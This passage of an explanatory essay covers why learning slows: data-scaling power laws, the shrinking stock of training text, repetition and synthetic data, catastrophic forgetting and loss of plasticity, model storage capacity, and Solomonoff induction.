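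For the bent coin, the avoidable loss halves each time the number of tosses doubles. It falls much more slowly for text, and *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) offers a simple explanation. The paper models a learner that can only memorise, in a world with an infinite list of separate facts, where fact number *i* comes up with probability *θ*ᵢ. The learner answers correctly only if it has met the fact before.

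The chance that fact *i* has not come up in *n* examples is (1 − *θ*ᵢ)^*n*, and the chance that it comes up next is *θ*ᵢ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all facts gives the expected error:

Σ *θ*ᵢ (1 − *θ*ᵢ)^*n*

After *n* examples, the learner has nearly always seen the facts much more common than one in *n*, so they add almost nothing to its error. It has seen hardly any of the facts much rarer than that. Its error is therefore roughly the combined probability of all the facts rarer than one in *n*.

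Suppose a fact's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common fact is a hundred times rarer than the first. After 100 examples the learner has met roughly the ten most common facts, and after 10,000 it has met roughly the hundred most common. The facts past the *k*th have a combined probability of about 1/*k*, so the error falls from about one in ten to about one in a hundred. A hundred times as much data makes the error ten times smaller, which is a power law with an exponent of one half.

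More generally, if the frequency of the fact ranked *i* is proportional to 1/*i*^(1+*s*), the error is proportional to 1/*n*^(*s*/(1+*s*)). To match the corrected exponent of 0.37, the frequency would have to be proportional to 1/*i*^1.58.

The result depends on a long tail of rare facts. If the world held ten equally common facts, the error would drop below 1% after 44 examples and soon vanish. Words in books have such a tail, and when Hutter tested the model on about 20,000 words from a book, a power law fitted the error reasonably well. The error eventually fell faster than the power law because the sample contained a finite number of different words.

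In this model the learner never runs out of facts, so it never stops learning, but each new fact is rarer than the last and so is useful less often. Hutter admits that the model is "totally unrealistic" as an account of neural networks, which generalise to cases they have never seen, though he thinks it captures a true reason for the power law.

Another theory starts from generalisation and concerns the size of the model, whereas Hutter's concerns the amount of data. To estimate an unknown curve, a learner can divide a line into short segments and find the curve's height in each. Halving the length of the segments doubles their number. On a surface, halving the spacing takes four times as many cells, and in *d* dimensions 2^*d* times as many. The error then falls as the number of cells to the power −1/*d*, so data that vary in many independent ways give a small exponent.

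In both theories, the exponent depends mainly on the data. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) extends this argument to learning in general, claiming that the shape of the curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur and less on the learner. If this is right, better training methods will get more out of each token, but returns will still diminish at the same rate.

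### How much text there is

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should divide extra compute evenly between model size and the amount of text, so that with a hundred times more compute they would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. This works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit gives the same ratio.

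Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared this growing demand with the supply in *Will we run out of data?* (2022). In their 2024 revision, they estimate that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each and about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, but that developers can use that portion several times. These two adjustments leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

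The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast is that a single training run will use the entire stock in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. If this continues, the date will be about a year earlier.

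That range has now begun. If the trend has held, the largest training sets in 2026 contain about 58 trillion tokens, or a seventh of the effective stock. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the makers of leading models such as GPT-4 had stopped publishing these figures by 2024. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) regard the shortage of high-quality text as already here: "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They say the constraint is tighter still in mathematics, programming and languages with little written material.

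A lot of text, mostly on social media and in private messages, is out of search engines' reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that including it would raise the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens but delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using it would also gravely violate people's privacy. Because demand grows exponentially, even ten times as much text would delay the shortage by only 2.6 years.

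Using up the general stock of text may limit models only slightly, because the data term would by then have fallen to between 0.01 and 0.03 nats, if the formula still holds at that scale. A shortage of specialised text is more serious. In a field with only a few billion tokens of good writing, more text would still improve a model substantially, and the rest of the web can't fully make up for what the field's specialists haven't written.

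### Reading the same text again

The simplest remedy for a shortage of text is to train on the same text for more than one complete pass, or epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure the effect of repetition. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once.

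Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller amount of new text:

*D*′ = *U* × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15)))

where *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would do as much good. The 15 comes from fitting the experiments.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.5 × |
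| 40 | 14.9 × |
| no limit | 16 × |

By this formula, repeating a text forever helps no more than having 16 times as much text. With the corrected exponent, 16 times as much text would divide the data term by 2.8.

Real models do worse than this when they are trained on the same text too many times. They begin to overfit, which means they memorise accidental details of the training text and get worse at predicting other text. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and found that each extra pass did more harm than the last, and that larger models overfitted sooner. They added a penalty for overfitting to the loss formula and tested the new formula on 500 million unique tokens. For the same compute, the earlier formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09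 nats lower.

Muennighoff and colleagues had suspected that a suitable safeguard would prevent overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found one while studying how well a model could do with scarce text and unlimited compute. They asked this because compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%.

They gave every method the same 200 million tokens of web text. The standard method was to add parameters and passes until overfitting set in, and its best loss was 3.75 nats. They then increased weight decay, a pressure during training that keeps the parameters small and so discourages memorising. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models always did better, and the losses for four model sizes followed the curve

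3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02

with *N* in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, which is the ceiling for that method on that text.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the limit further. One explanation is that each model picks up different clues in the text, so together they use more of them. With infinitely many models, each infinitely large, the estimated loss is 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that loss, and 3.75 times as much to match five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Kim and colleagues also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

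The ceiling set by a fixed amount of text can therefore move when the method changes, as it did for Khatri's models that learned from reward. It is unclear how far it can move, because the experiments used tens of thousands of times less text than Llama 3 and the limits come from extending curves through a handful of points. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. All the methods improved with more text at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and appeared to approach similar floors. The better methods were ahead by a constant factor, as one would expect if the exponent depends on the text rather than the method.

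When demand for text grows exponentially, a one-time gain in efficiency delays a shortage only briefly. If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold gain postpones the shortage by less than two years. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random parts of the input during training is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, which covers less than four months of growth at that rate. Developers would have to keep finding such improvements to keep postponing the shortage.

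There is good reason to think that many ways of learning more from the same text remain to be found. *Won't we run out of data before AI goes all the way?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people learn from far less data than machines do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, or roughly 270 million tokens. This is close to the amount of text in the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, whose models could barely answer simple science questions. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, since they also see, touch and act, and they inherit a brain shaped by evolution. It does show that a mind can learn far more from a given amount of text than current models do, but not how long researchers will take to build a system that can. The companion's claim that a data shortage would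 only slow researchers down rests on the field's past success.

### Learning from machine-written text

Language models can also write their own training data. OpenAI's systems alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues. At that rate they would write 36.5 trillion words a year, not far below the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the main public archive of the web.

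In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned that if each model learns from the previous model's output, information about the original human text can disappear and the output can become more uniform and less realistic. Researchers call this model collapse.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose one sentence in a collection of a thousand contains a rare expression, and the next collection is made by drawing a thousand sentences from the first at random, allowing repeats. The chance of never drawing the sentence with the rare expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it isn't drawn, it can't appear in any later collection. After enough rounds, every sentence in the collection is a copy of a single original. The rare facts that take longest to learn in Hutter's model therefore disappear first.

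Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the real text and add the generated text to it. In the example, the rare sentence would stay in the collection whatever happened to the copies. Experiments by Kim and colleagues support this claim. Kim's team trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million real tokens, used it to generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model did much better than the first and matched the limit that the weight-decay method would reach with infinitely many parameters.

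A fresh model trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by a first model can do better than the first. The generated text contains no information that the first model lacked, but that model hadn't made full use of its training text. Training a fresh model on the mixture has some of the same effect as averaging two models. A method like this can bring a model closer to the best possible result for a given text, but the generated text won't contain a discovery that nobody has made or the result of an election that the first model never read about.

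Fresh information has to come from outside the model. A proof checker supplies some by rejecting wrong proofs, which is why learning from reward can add to the stock of data. Model collapse, the degradation of models trained on model output, is therefore a weak argument for a ceiling, especially since developers can keep the human text written before chatbots existed. New text is a greater difficulty, because a crawl of today's web collects both human and machine writing, which are hard to tell apart.

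### Small gains in loss, large gains in ability

Language models may still have much to learn even if their loss can fall by only a few per cent more, because loss is an average over all text, and much of that text tests nothing important. Suppose one token in a thousand requires a particular skill, such as carrying a digit in a sum, and a model raises its probability for the right token in those places from 10% to 90%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.2 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. By the corrected fit, more text could have lowered Chinchilla's loss by another 0.075 nats, which leaves room for more than thirty skills of this kind.

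A small drop in a program's error rate can greatly improve its chance of completing a long task. A program that makes a mistake in 2% of its steps has a 13% chance of completing a hundred steps without one. At 1% the chance is 37%, and at 0.1% it is 90%. Each time the error rate halves, the program can handle tasks about twice as long with the same reliability. If the error rate falls as a power law in compute while compute grows exponentially, the length of task the program can manage also grows exponentially, even though each halving requires many times more compute than the one before.

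A lower loss doesn't show which of a model's skills have improved. DeepMind tested its loss formula by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla's loss per byte on a sample of ordinary web pages was only 3.5% lower than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. The gains were uneven, and Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher on college mathematics.

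Measuring ability directly is difficult because most tests are informative for only a few years. Benchmark stitching addresses this by combining many tests of different difficulty, and Genewein and colleagues call it a sound basis for extrapolation. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical fit to place every model and test on one scale, which is possible because different models have been scored on some of the same tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the best model a score of 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. That is about 14 points a year, and Epoch found that the pace had nearly doubled after April 2024.

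The index shows that ability, as these tests measure it, hasn't levelled off. It can't show whether returns are diminishing in any absolute sense, because its points, like Elo points, have no natural size. If effective compute also grew about tenfold a year, each tenfold increase added roughly 14 points, which matches the curve log *t*. The index also can't separate the contribution of text from that of reward, because all the recent top-scoring models learned from both.

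Results on a single test, FrontierMath Tier 4, give a very different impression. The test is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that software can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the AI news outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which could have lowered the early scores, and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. But errors on that scale can't explain a rise this large.

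Even steady progress can produce a jump like this. If the odds of solving a problem multiply by the same factor each month, the score on a fixed test stays near zero, climbs quickly and then flattens near 100%. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1, so the odds rose nearly 800-fold in 14 months. Another 800-fold rise would add only 2.4 points to the score. The score flattens because the test has a maximum, and a model could go on improving for years at mathematics that the 43 problems don't cover.

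## Neural networks that must keep learning after training

GPT-6 Astra, which solved problems that earlier models could not, was a new model that OpenAI had trained, not an earlier one that had kept learning. Silver and Sutton's agent would instead have to keep changing its own parameters (also called weights) while it worked. Researchers call this continual learning, which means learning during use without losing what the system learned before. Ordinary training methods fail at it because new learning destroys old knowledge and because, after enough training, the network becomes bad at learning anything.

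### How new learning overwrites old

A neural network stores different facts in overlapping sets of parameters. Most parameters help with many tasks, and training on one task changes them regardless of the effect on the others.

A network with only two parameters can show the problem. It multiplies its first input by *u*, multiplies its second by *v*, and adds the results. Task A is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1), and task B is to answer 0 when they are (1, 0). Both parameters start at 0. Training on A raises them equally until each is 1 and the answer is 2. Training on B then lowers *u* to 0 but doesn't change *v*, because *v* has no effect on the answer to B. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has dropped to 1.

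The network could have done both tasks, since *u* = 0 and *v* = 2 solves them. It forgot A because nothing in the training on B penalised a wrong answer to A. If training alternates between the two, *v* goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. Larger networks can forget so suddenly that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, a problem McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989.

The oldest remedy, replay, alternates between old and new material. A University of Alberta lecture traces it to 1987, when Hinton and Plaut used rehearsal to "deblur old memories". IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two others. One limits changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, as DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation did in 2017. The other adds parameters for new skills. But replay requires keeping the old data and using compute to train on it again,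 protected parameters are less available for new tasks, and a network that adds parameters has to keep growing for as long as it learns.

AI companies mostly avoid the problem by training a new model on the old and new data together. If new data arrive in equal batches and a company retrains on everything after each one, the tenth round processes ten batches and all ten rounds together process 55, whereas a continual learner would process only 10. Small changes can be made with less computation through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a few extra parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA is less suited to large changes. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compares the extra parameters to sticky notes in a cookbook and says that no reasonable number of notes would turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

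### How a network loses the ability to learn

Replay doesn't prevent the second failure, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues gave networks long series of tasks to test whether they could still learn.

Their first series of tasks used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 1,000 classes and made each task a choice between two of them, such as cats and houses, which gives about half a million possible tasks. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going over them 250 times, and then classified 200 images it hadn't seen. They never tested it on earlier pairs, so forgetting could not lower its score. The tasks also didn't get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of the images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, networks trained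 in the ordinary way did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, and some did worse.

The second series used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network began with five classes and received five more at a time, while continuing to train on all the earlier photographs. For comparison, the team trained a new network from scratch at every stage. At first the original network was more accurate than the new one, because its earlier learning helped. Its lead was gone after 40 classes, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate.

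In the third test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reward. The training method was PPO, which developers also use to train language models on human feedback. When the team changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about three million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt. Its own behaviour had changed, which changed the data that the network was learning from. This is a warning for Silver and Sutton's plan, because an agent that generates its own experience will always be learning from changing data.

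Dohare and colleagues found three problems inside the networks as plasticity fell. First, many units died. A typical unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training pushes its parameters so far that it outputs zero for every example, small changes to those parameters no longer affect the loss, so training stops adjusting them. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died at one setting. With Adam, one of the most widely used training methods, about 60% died. Second, the parameters kept growing, which tends to slow learning because a step that suits one parameter becomes too large or too small for another. Third, the units became more alike, so a layer with thousands of them could do no more than a much smaller layer. These problems don't fully explain the loss of plasticity, since a common technique called dropout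 made it worse without making any of the three noticeably worse.

A new network has small, varied, random parameters, and ordinary training gradually uses up that variety. The team's algorithm, continual backpropagation, puts some of it back. It keeps a usefulness score for every unit and updates the score at each training step:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × Σ |outgoing weights|

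A unit scores highly if it is often active and has strong connections to the next layer. From time to time the algorithm resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit's score also starts at zero, so the algorithm doesn't reset it again until it has had time to become useful. Resets are rare, with about one every 200 updates in the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network.

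With this addition, networks were still learning well after 5,000 ImageNet tasks, the gap on CIFAR-100 disappeared, and the robot on the unchanging floor kept improving for all 50 million steps. A plain penalty on large weights also helped in many of the tests. Loss of plasticity therefore seems to be a fault in the usual training methods rather than a limit on what neural networks can learn. However, the networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues couldn't run such tests on large language models because a single training run costs millions of dollars. In the digit test, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones but still lost some.

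### How much a network can store

A network that kept its plasticity and forgot nothing would eventually run out of storage capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this capacity by training models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn and can only be memorised.

Each training example was a string of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. After training, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write each string down with the model's help, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. If that comes to 104 bits, the model must be storing the other 600. Adding up the savings over all the strings gives the total stored in the model.

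The team did this for models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The models memorized small collections of strings completely. As the collections grew, the amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to represent each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much models can store when they learn facts instead of strings. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers, so each person's details came to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Models stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter, in a form they could use to answer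 questions.

For a model to store that much, each fact had to appear about 1,000 times during training. With 100 appearances, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 appearances, although marking the useful text with a special label reduced the loss to a factor of two. In practice, then, rare facts are harder to learn both because they take longer to appear, as in Hutter's theory, and because one appearance is seldom enough.

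The measured capacity varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris's method to a different family of models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits per parameter for the small add-ons that LoRA trains. Better training might store more information in the same network, so these figures are closer to lower bounds than exact limits.

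For a model with a trillion parameters, they give the following totals.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |

The last row is a rough guide, because it extrapolates by a factor of 50,000 from models with at most 20 million parameters. Its 450 gigabytes would fit on a laptop's drive. According to the corrected version of DeepMind's loss formula, each of Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens contains about 2.6 bits that even a perfect model could not predict, or 39 trillion bits in all. A trillion-parameter model could store less than a tenth of that. A high-definition video stream of five million bits a second would fill the model's capacity in a little over eight days.

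A learner of fixed size must therefore forget or compress. Compressing means replacing separate cases with a rule that covers them. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers takes about 16 million bits, while a program that multiplies needs a few thousand at most. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn general patterns. Performance on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once there was more text than the model could store. The researchers suggest this may be because a model that can't store each passage separately has to share information between them, in which case limited memory can help a system to learn.

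Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from rules and have to be memorized. Once a learner has found all the patterns it can, it must either choose which details to discard or add more memory, and physics limits how much memory it can add.

### A world larger than the learner

Sutton and Javed's Big World Hypothesis holds that learners normally face this shortage of capacity. The Alberta research institute Amii (2023), announcing a talk by Javed, said that on many problems an agent can't represent the best way to behave, even with infinite data. It can only keep revising an approximation, a process researchers call tracking.

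Suppose a program must predict each day's temperature but can store only one number. The temperature swings smoothly between 2°C in January and 18°C in July. If the program always stores the yearly average, 10°C, it will be wrong by 8 degrees in midwinter and midsummer. If it keeps replacing its number with the average of the past week, it will never be wrong by more than about half a degree. It must keep learning forever to stay that accurate, but it is no more accurate in its tenth year than in its second. A program that could store the average, the size of the swing and the date of the peak could predict the whole cycle and stop learning.

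Whether learning has to continue depends on how large the learner is compared with the patterns in its world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that the learner is always smaller than its world because it is part of that world. They model the world as an unlimited computation and the agent as a finite program running inside it, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. Adding capacity to the agent never makes it as large as the world. They also prove that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

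That proof depends on the agent's goal, "interactivity", which means behaving in ever more complex ways while its behaviour stays predictable from its past experience. An agent with this goal has to keep learning almost by definition, but a program that aims to play perfect checkers doesn't, however large the world around it. The experiments are harder to dismiss. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep up interactivity, while simplified linear networks got better at it as they grew.

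*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Javed and Sutton's argument that more powerful computers won't remove the need to keep learning. Better computers also let an agent sense the world in finer detail, they argue, so it has more to take in. The same work contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. This hypothesis holds that large models trained on different data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, because they are all approaching the same underlying reality. If that is right, a big enough model might capture how the world works and need little further learning.

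The two hypotheses are probably right about different things. The laws of motion fit on a page and don't go out of date, so a superintelligence could finish learning mechanics. The prices in every shop, the gossip in an office and the plans of a rival company would take far more space to record, and much of what anyone knows about them is wrong within a year. A superintelligence could therefore have to keep tracking its competitors for ever, especially if they are also learning.

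### Oak Lab and the cure for forgetting

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the company is in Toronto and that Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient". According to Sequoia Capital, the founders want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

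He had earlier been more cautious. According to The Decoder, he said in a talk that his agent design, also called Oak, was still out of reach because it needed algorithms that could learn continually without forgetting. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes part of the proposed solution. Each weight has its own step size, which controls how much training changes it, and the system learns the step sizes as well as the weights.

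This could work very well in the two-parameter network. If *u* had a tiny step size while the network learned task A, *v* would rise almost to 2 by itself, and learning task B would then undo almost nothing. But *u*'s step size would have to be reduced before the network had trained on task B. The network could learn to do this from earlier tasks if they resembled the later ones, but earlier tasks would not help with a wholly new kind of task.

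The published results on continual backpropagation show that a network can stay able to learn, but they don't show that the method prevents forgetting. In the CIFAR-100 test, the network kept all the old photographs to practise on. The algorithm may even encourage forgetting. A unit that matters only for an old task may stay silent during a new one, and its usefulness score then shrinks by 1% at each update. After 500 updates the score is less than 1% of what it was, which makes the unit a likely candidate for a reset. A program that tracks the weather can safely lose what it no longer uses, but a medical adviser needs to remember a dangerous complication that it sees only once in five years.

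### Long contexts, notes and new models

Many researchers think a system can manage without changing its parameters. A language model can pick up new words, rules and tasks from its context window, the text it can work with at one time. In January 2026 Transformer reported that several companies' models had context windows of one to two million tokens. A program can also store notes in a database and fetch the relevant ones. And every few months the company can train a new model that covers what has happened since the last one. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that simply scaling up such systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even without continual learning.

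Dwarkesh Patel sets out the argument for long contexts in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before rejecting it. New employees often take six months to become useful, he says, so perhaps a model only needs a window that holds six months of work. At 30,000 words a day, 125 working days come to only about 4.6 million tokens, a few times more than the windows that Transformer described.

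Keeping those tokens available takes much more memory than storing the text itself. For every token in its window, a model keeps a set of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, these take up about 330,000 bytes per token, so six months of work would need 1.5 terabytes, more than ten times as much as the model's parameters. Each token contains only two or three bits that a good model couldn't have predicted, so the window uses roughly a million times more memory than the new information requires. Newer designs use less memory, but the total still grows with every token.

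Patel argues that this can't continue, and that learning has to go back into the weights. People compress what they learn rather than carrying a growing transcript of their lives. He thinks this helps them to generalise, which fits what Morris and colleagues saw when their models ran out of capacity. He also considers the present arrangement wasteful. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes on running models for users. In this use, models work with real organisations and make real mistakes, but almost none of that experience improves them.

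He is less convincing about external notes, because a database can keep growing without slowing the model down. Databases suit facts particularly well. A model that can look up a customer's address doesn't need to store it in its parameters, so learning another address can't overwrite it. Skills are harder to write down. Notes on a difficult passage can help someone who already plays the piano well, but nobody learns to play by consulting notes at every bar. The model must also find the relevant note, which is difficult if the lesson came from a case that looked different on the surface.

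Regular retraining addresses more of Patel's complaint than the other two substitutes do. A company can train its next model on corrections collected from users, and starting that model from fresh random parameters avoids loss of plasticity altogether. El Destape's *Exjefes de Google y Apple se unen para lanzar la IA definitiva* reports that some AI programming tools already turn such corrections into frequent new versions. The series of models then keeps learning, although no single model learns after its training. Retraining is slow and favours lessons that many users share over the habits of one office, but nothing about the process requires it to stop. Whether one network does all the learning or many successive ones do matters little to whether machine learning could continue without end.

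### What laboratories had built by late 2026

Google's researchers have publicly gone furthest towards models that change their parameters during use. Their Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a large fixed model. The memory network changes its own parameters when it receives unexpected input. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with Hope, a system whose parts update at different speeds. The fast parts handle the immediate context, and the slow parts hold more stable patterns.

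A memory that changes at a single speed must trade learning new things against remembering old ones, while a mixture of speeds allows some of each. If a memory replaces 10% of its contents at each update, only 0.003% of an old lesson remains after 100 updates. If it replaces 0.1%, about 90% remains, but it has taken in only a tenth of whatever changed over the same period. According to IBM, Google reported that Hope predicted text better than a standard language model design. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results reduce interference between new and old learning but don't solve forgetting.

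In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By June 2026 released models were still generally fixed, according to El Destape's report on Trajectory, a new company that wants to change this with the support of Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Besides technical difficulty, there are safety and commercial reasons to keep models fixed. A model that learned from everyone who talked to it could pick up whatever malicious users chose to teach it, and Goodhart points out that customers trust a fixed model because it should work today if it worked yesterday.

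In November 2026 two groups had language models edit parameters directly, without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT let GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a small model's weights, which raised the small model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small change probably brought out an ability the model already had, as reinforcement learning often seems to do.

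The other group, led from the University of Illinois, gave a model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and a set of graded practice answers. In each session, the model could test up to 20 edits to itself and submit at most one. Eight sessions produced three submitted edits, and the best raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. No other group had repeated the experiment by late November. Each session began from the original weights, so the experiment didn't test whether successive edits could build on one another.

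## An ideal learner with unlimited computing time

The limits described so far belong to particular systems. A better method might remove KataGo's blind spots, learn more from a fixed stock of text or stop a network from forgetting. Theorists look for limits that no method can avoid by studying a learner with unlimited memory and computing time, which is limited only by the data and by mathematics itself.

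### Every program is a hypothesis

The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described this learner in 1964. It reads a sequence of binary digits and gives a probability for each possible next digit. Computers store all data as 0s and 1s, so the digits could represent pictures, text or weather records.

Solomonoff induction predicts the next digit in a sequence of digits by treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from. A program *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. When a new digit arrives, the learner discards every program that would have printed something else. The probability it gives to a possible next digit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting that digit.

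Suppose the data so far are 0101. A 10-bit program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits them, and so does a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. An 8-bit program that prints only 0s started with more weight than either, but the learner discarded it at the second digit. If no other programs were left, the 10-bit program would have 16 times the weight of the 14-bit one, and the learner would give the next digit a 16/17 probability of being 0, or about 94%. If the next digit were 1, the learner would discard the 10-bit program and keep the 14-bit one.

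Some programs give probabilities instead of definite digits, and they lose more weight the less likely they had rated the digit that appeared. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, traces the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest.

### A finite amount to learn

How much the learner gets wrong depends on the source's Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A record of a million coin tosses nearly always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself can reproduce it. The first million digits of π have a far lower complexity, since a short program can calculate them.

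In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the learner's total error is finite for any computable source. In symbols,

Σ E[(*M* − *μ*)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*(*μ*)

where *M* is the learner's probability that the next digit is 0, *μ* is the true probability, and E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. The sum covers every step of an infinite future. (The exact bound also has an added constant that doesn't depend on the source.)

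If the shortest description of the source is 1,000 bits long, the bound on the sum of squared errors is 0.3466 × 1,000, or about 347. The sum can stay below that bound forever only if the errors shrink towards zero. Each step at which the learner's probability is wrong by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be no more than about 35,000 such steps. The learner's total loss over the whole future exceeds the unavoidable minimum by at most *K* bits, which here is 1,000.

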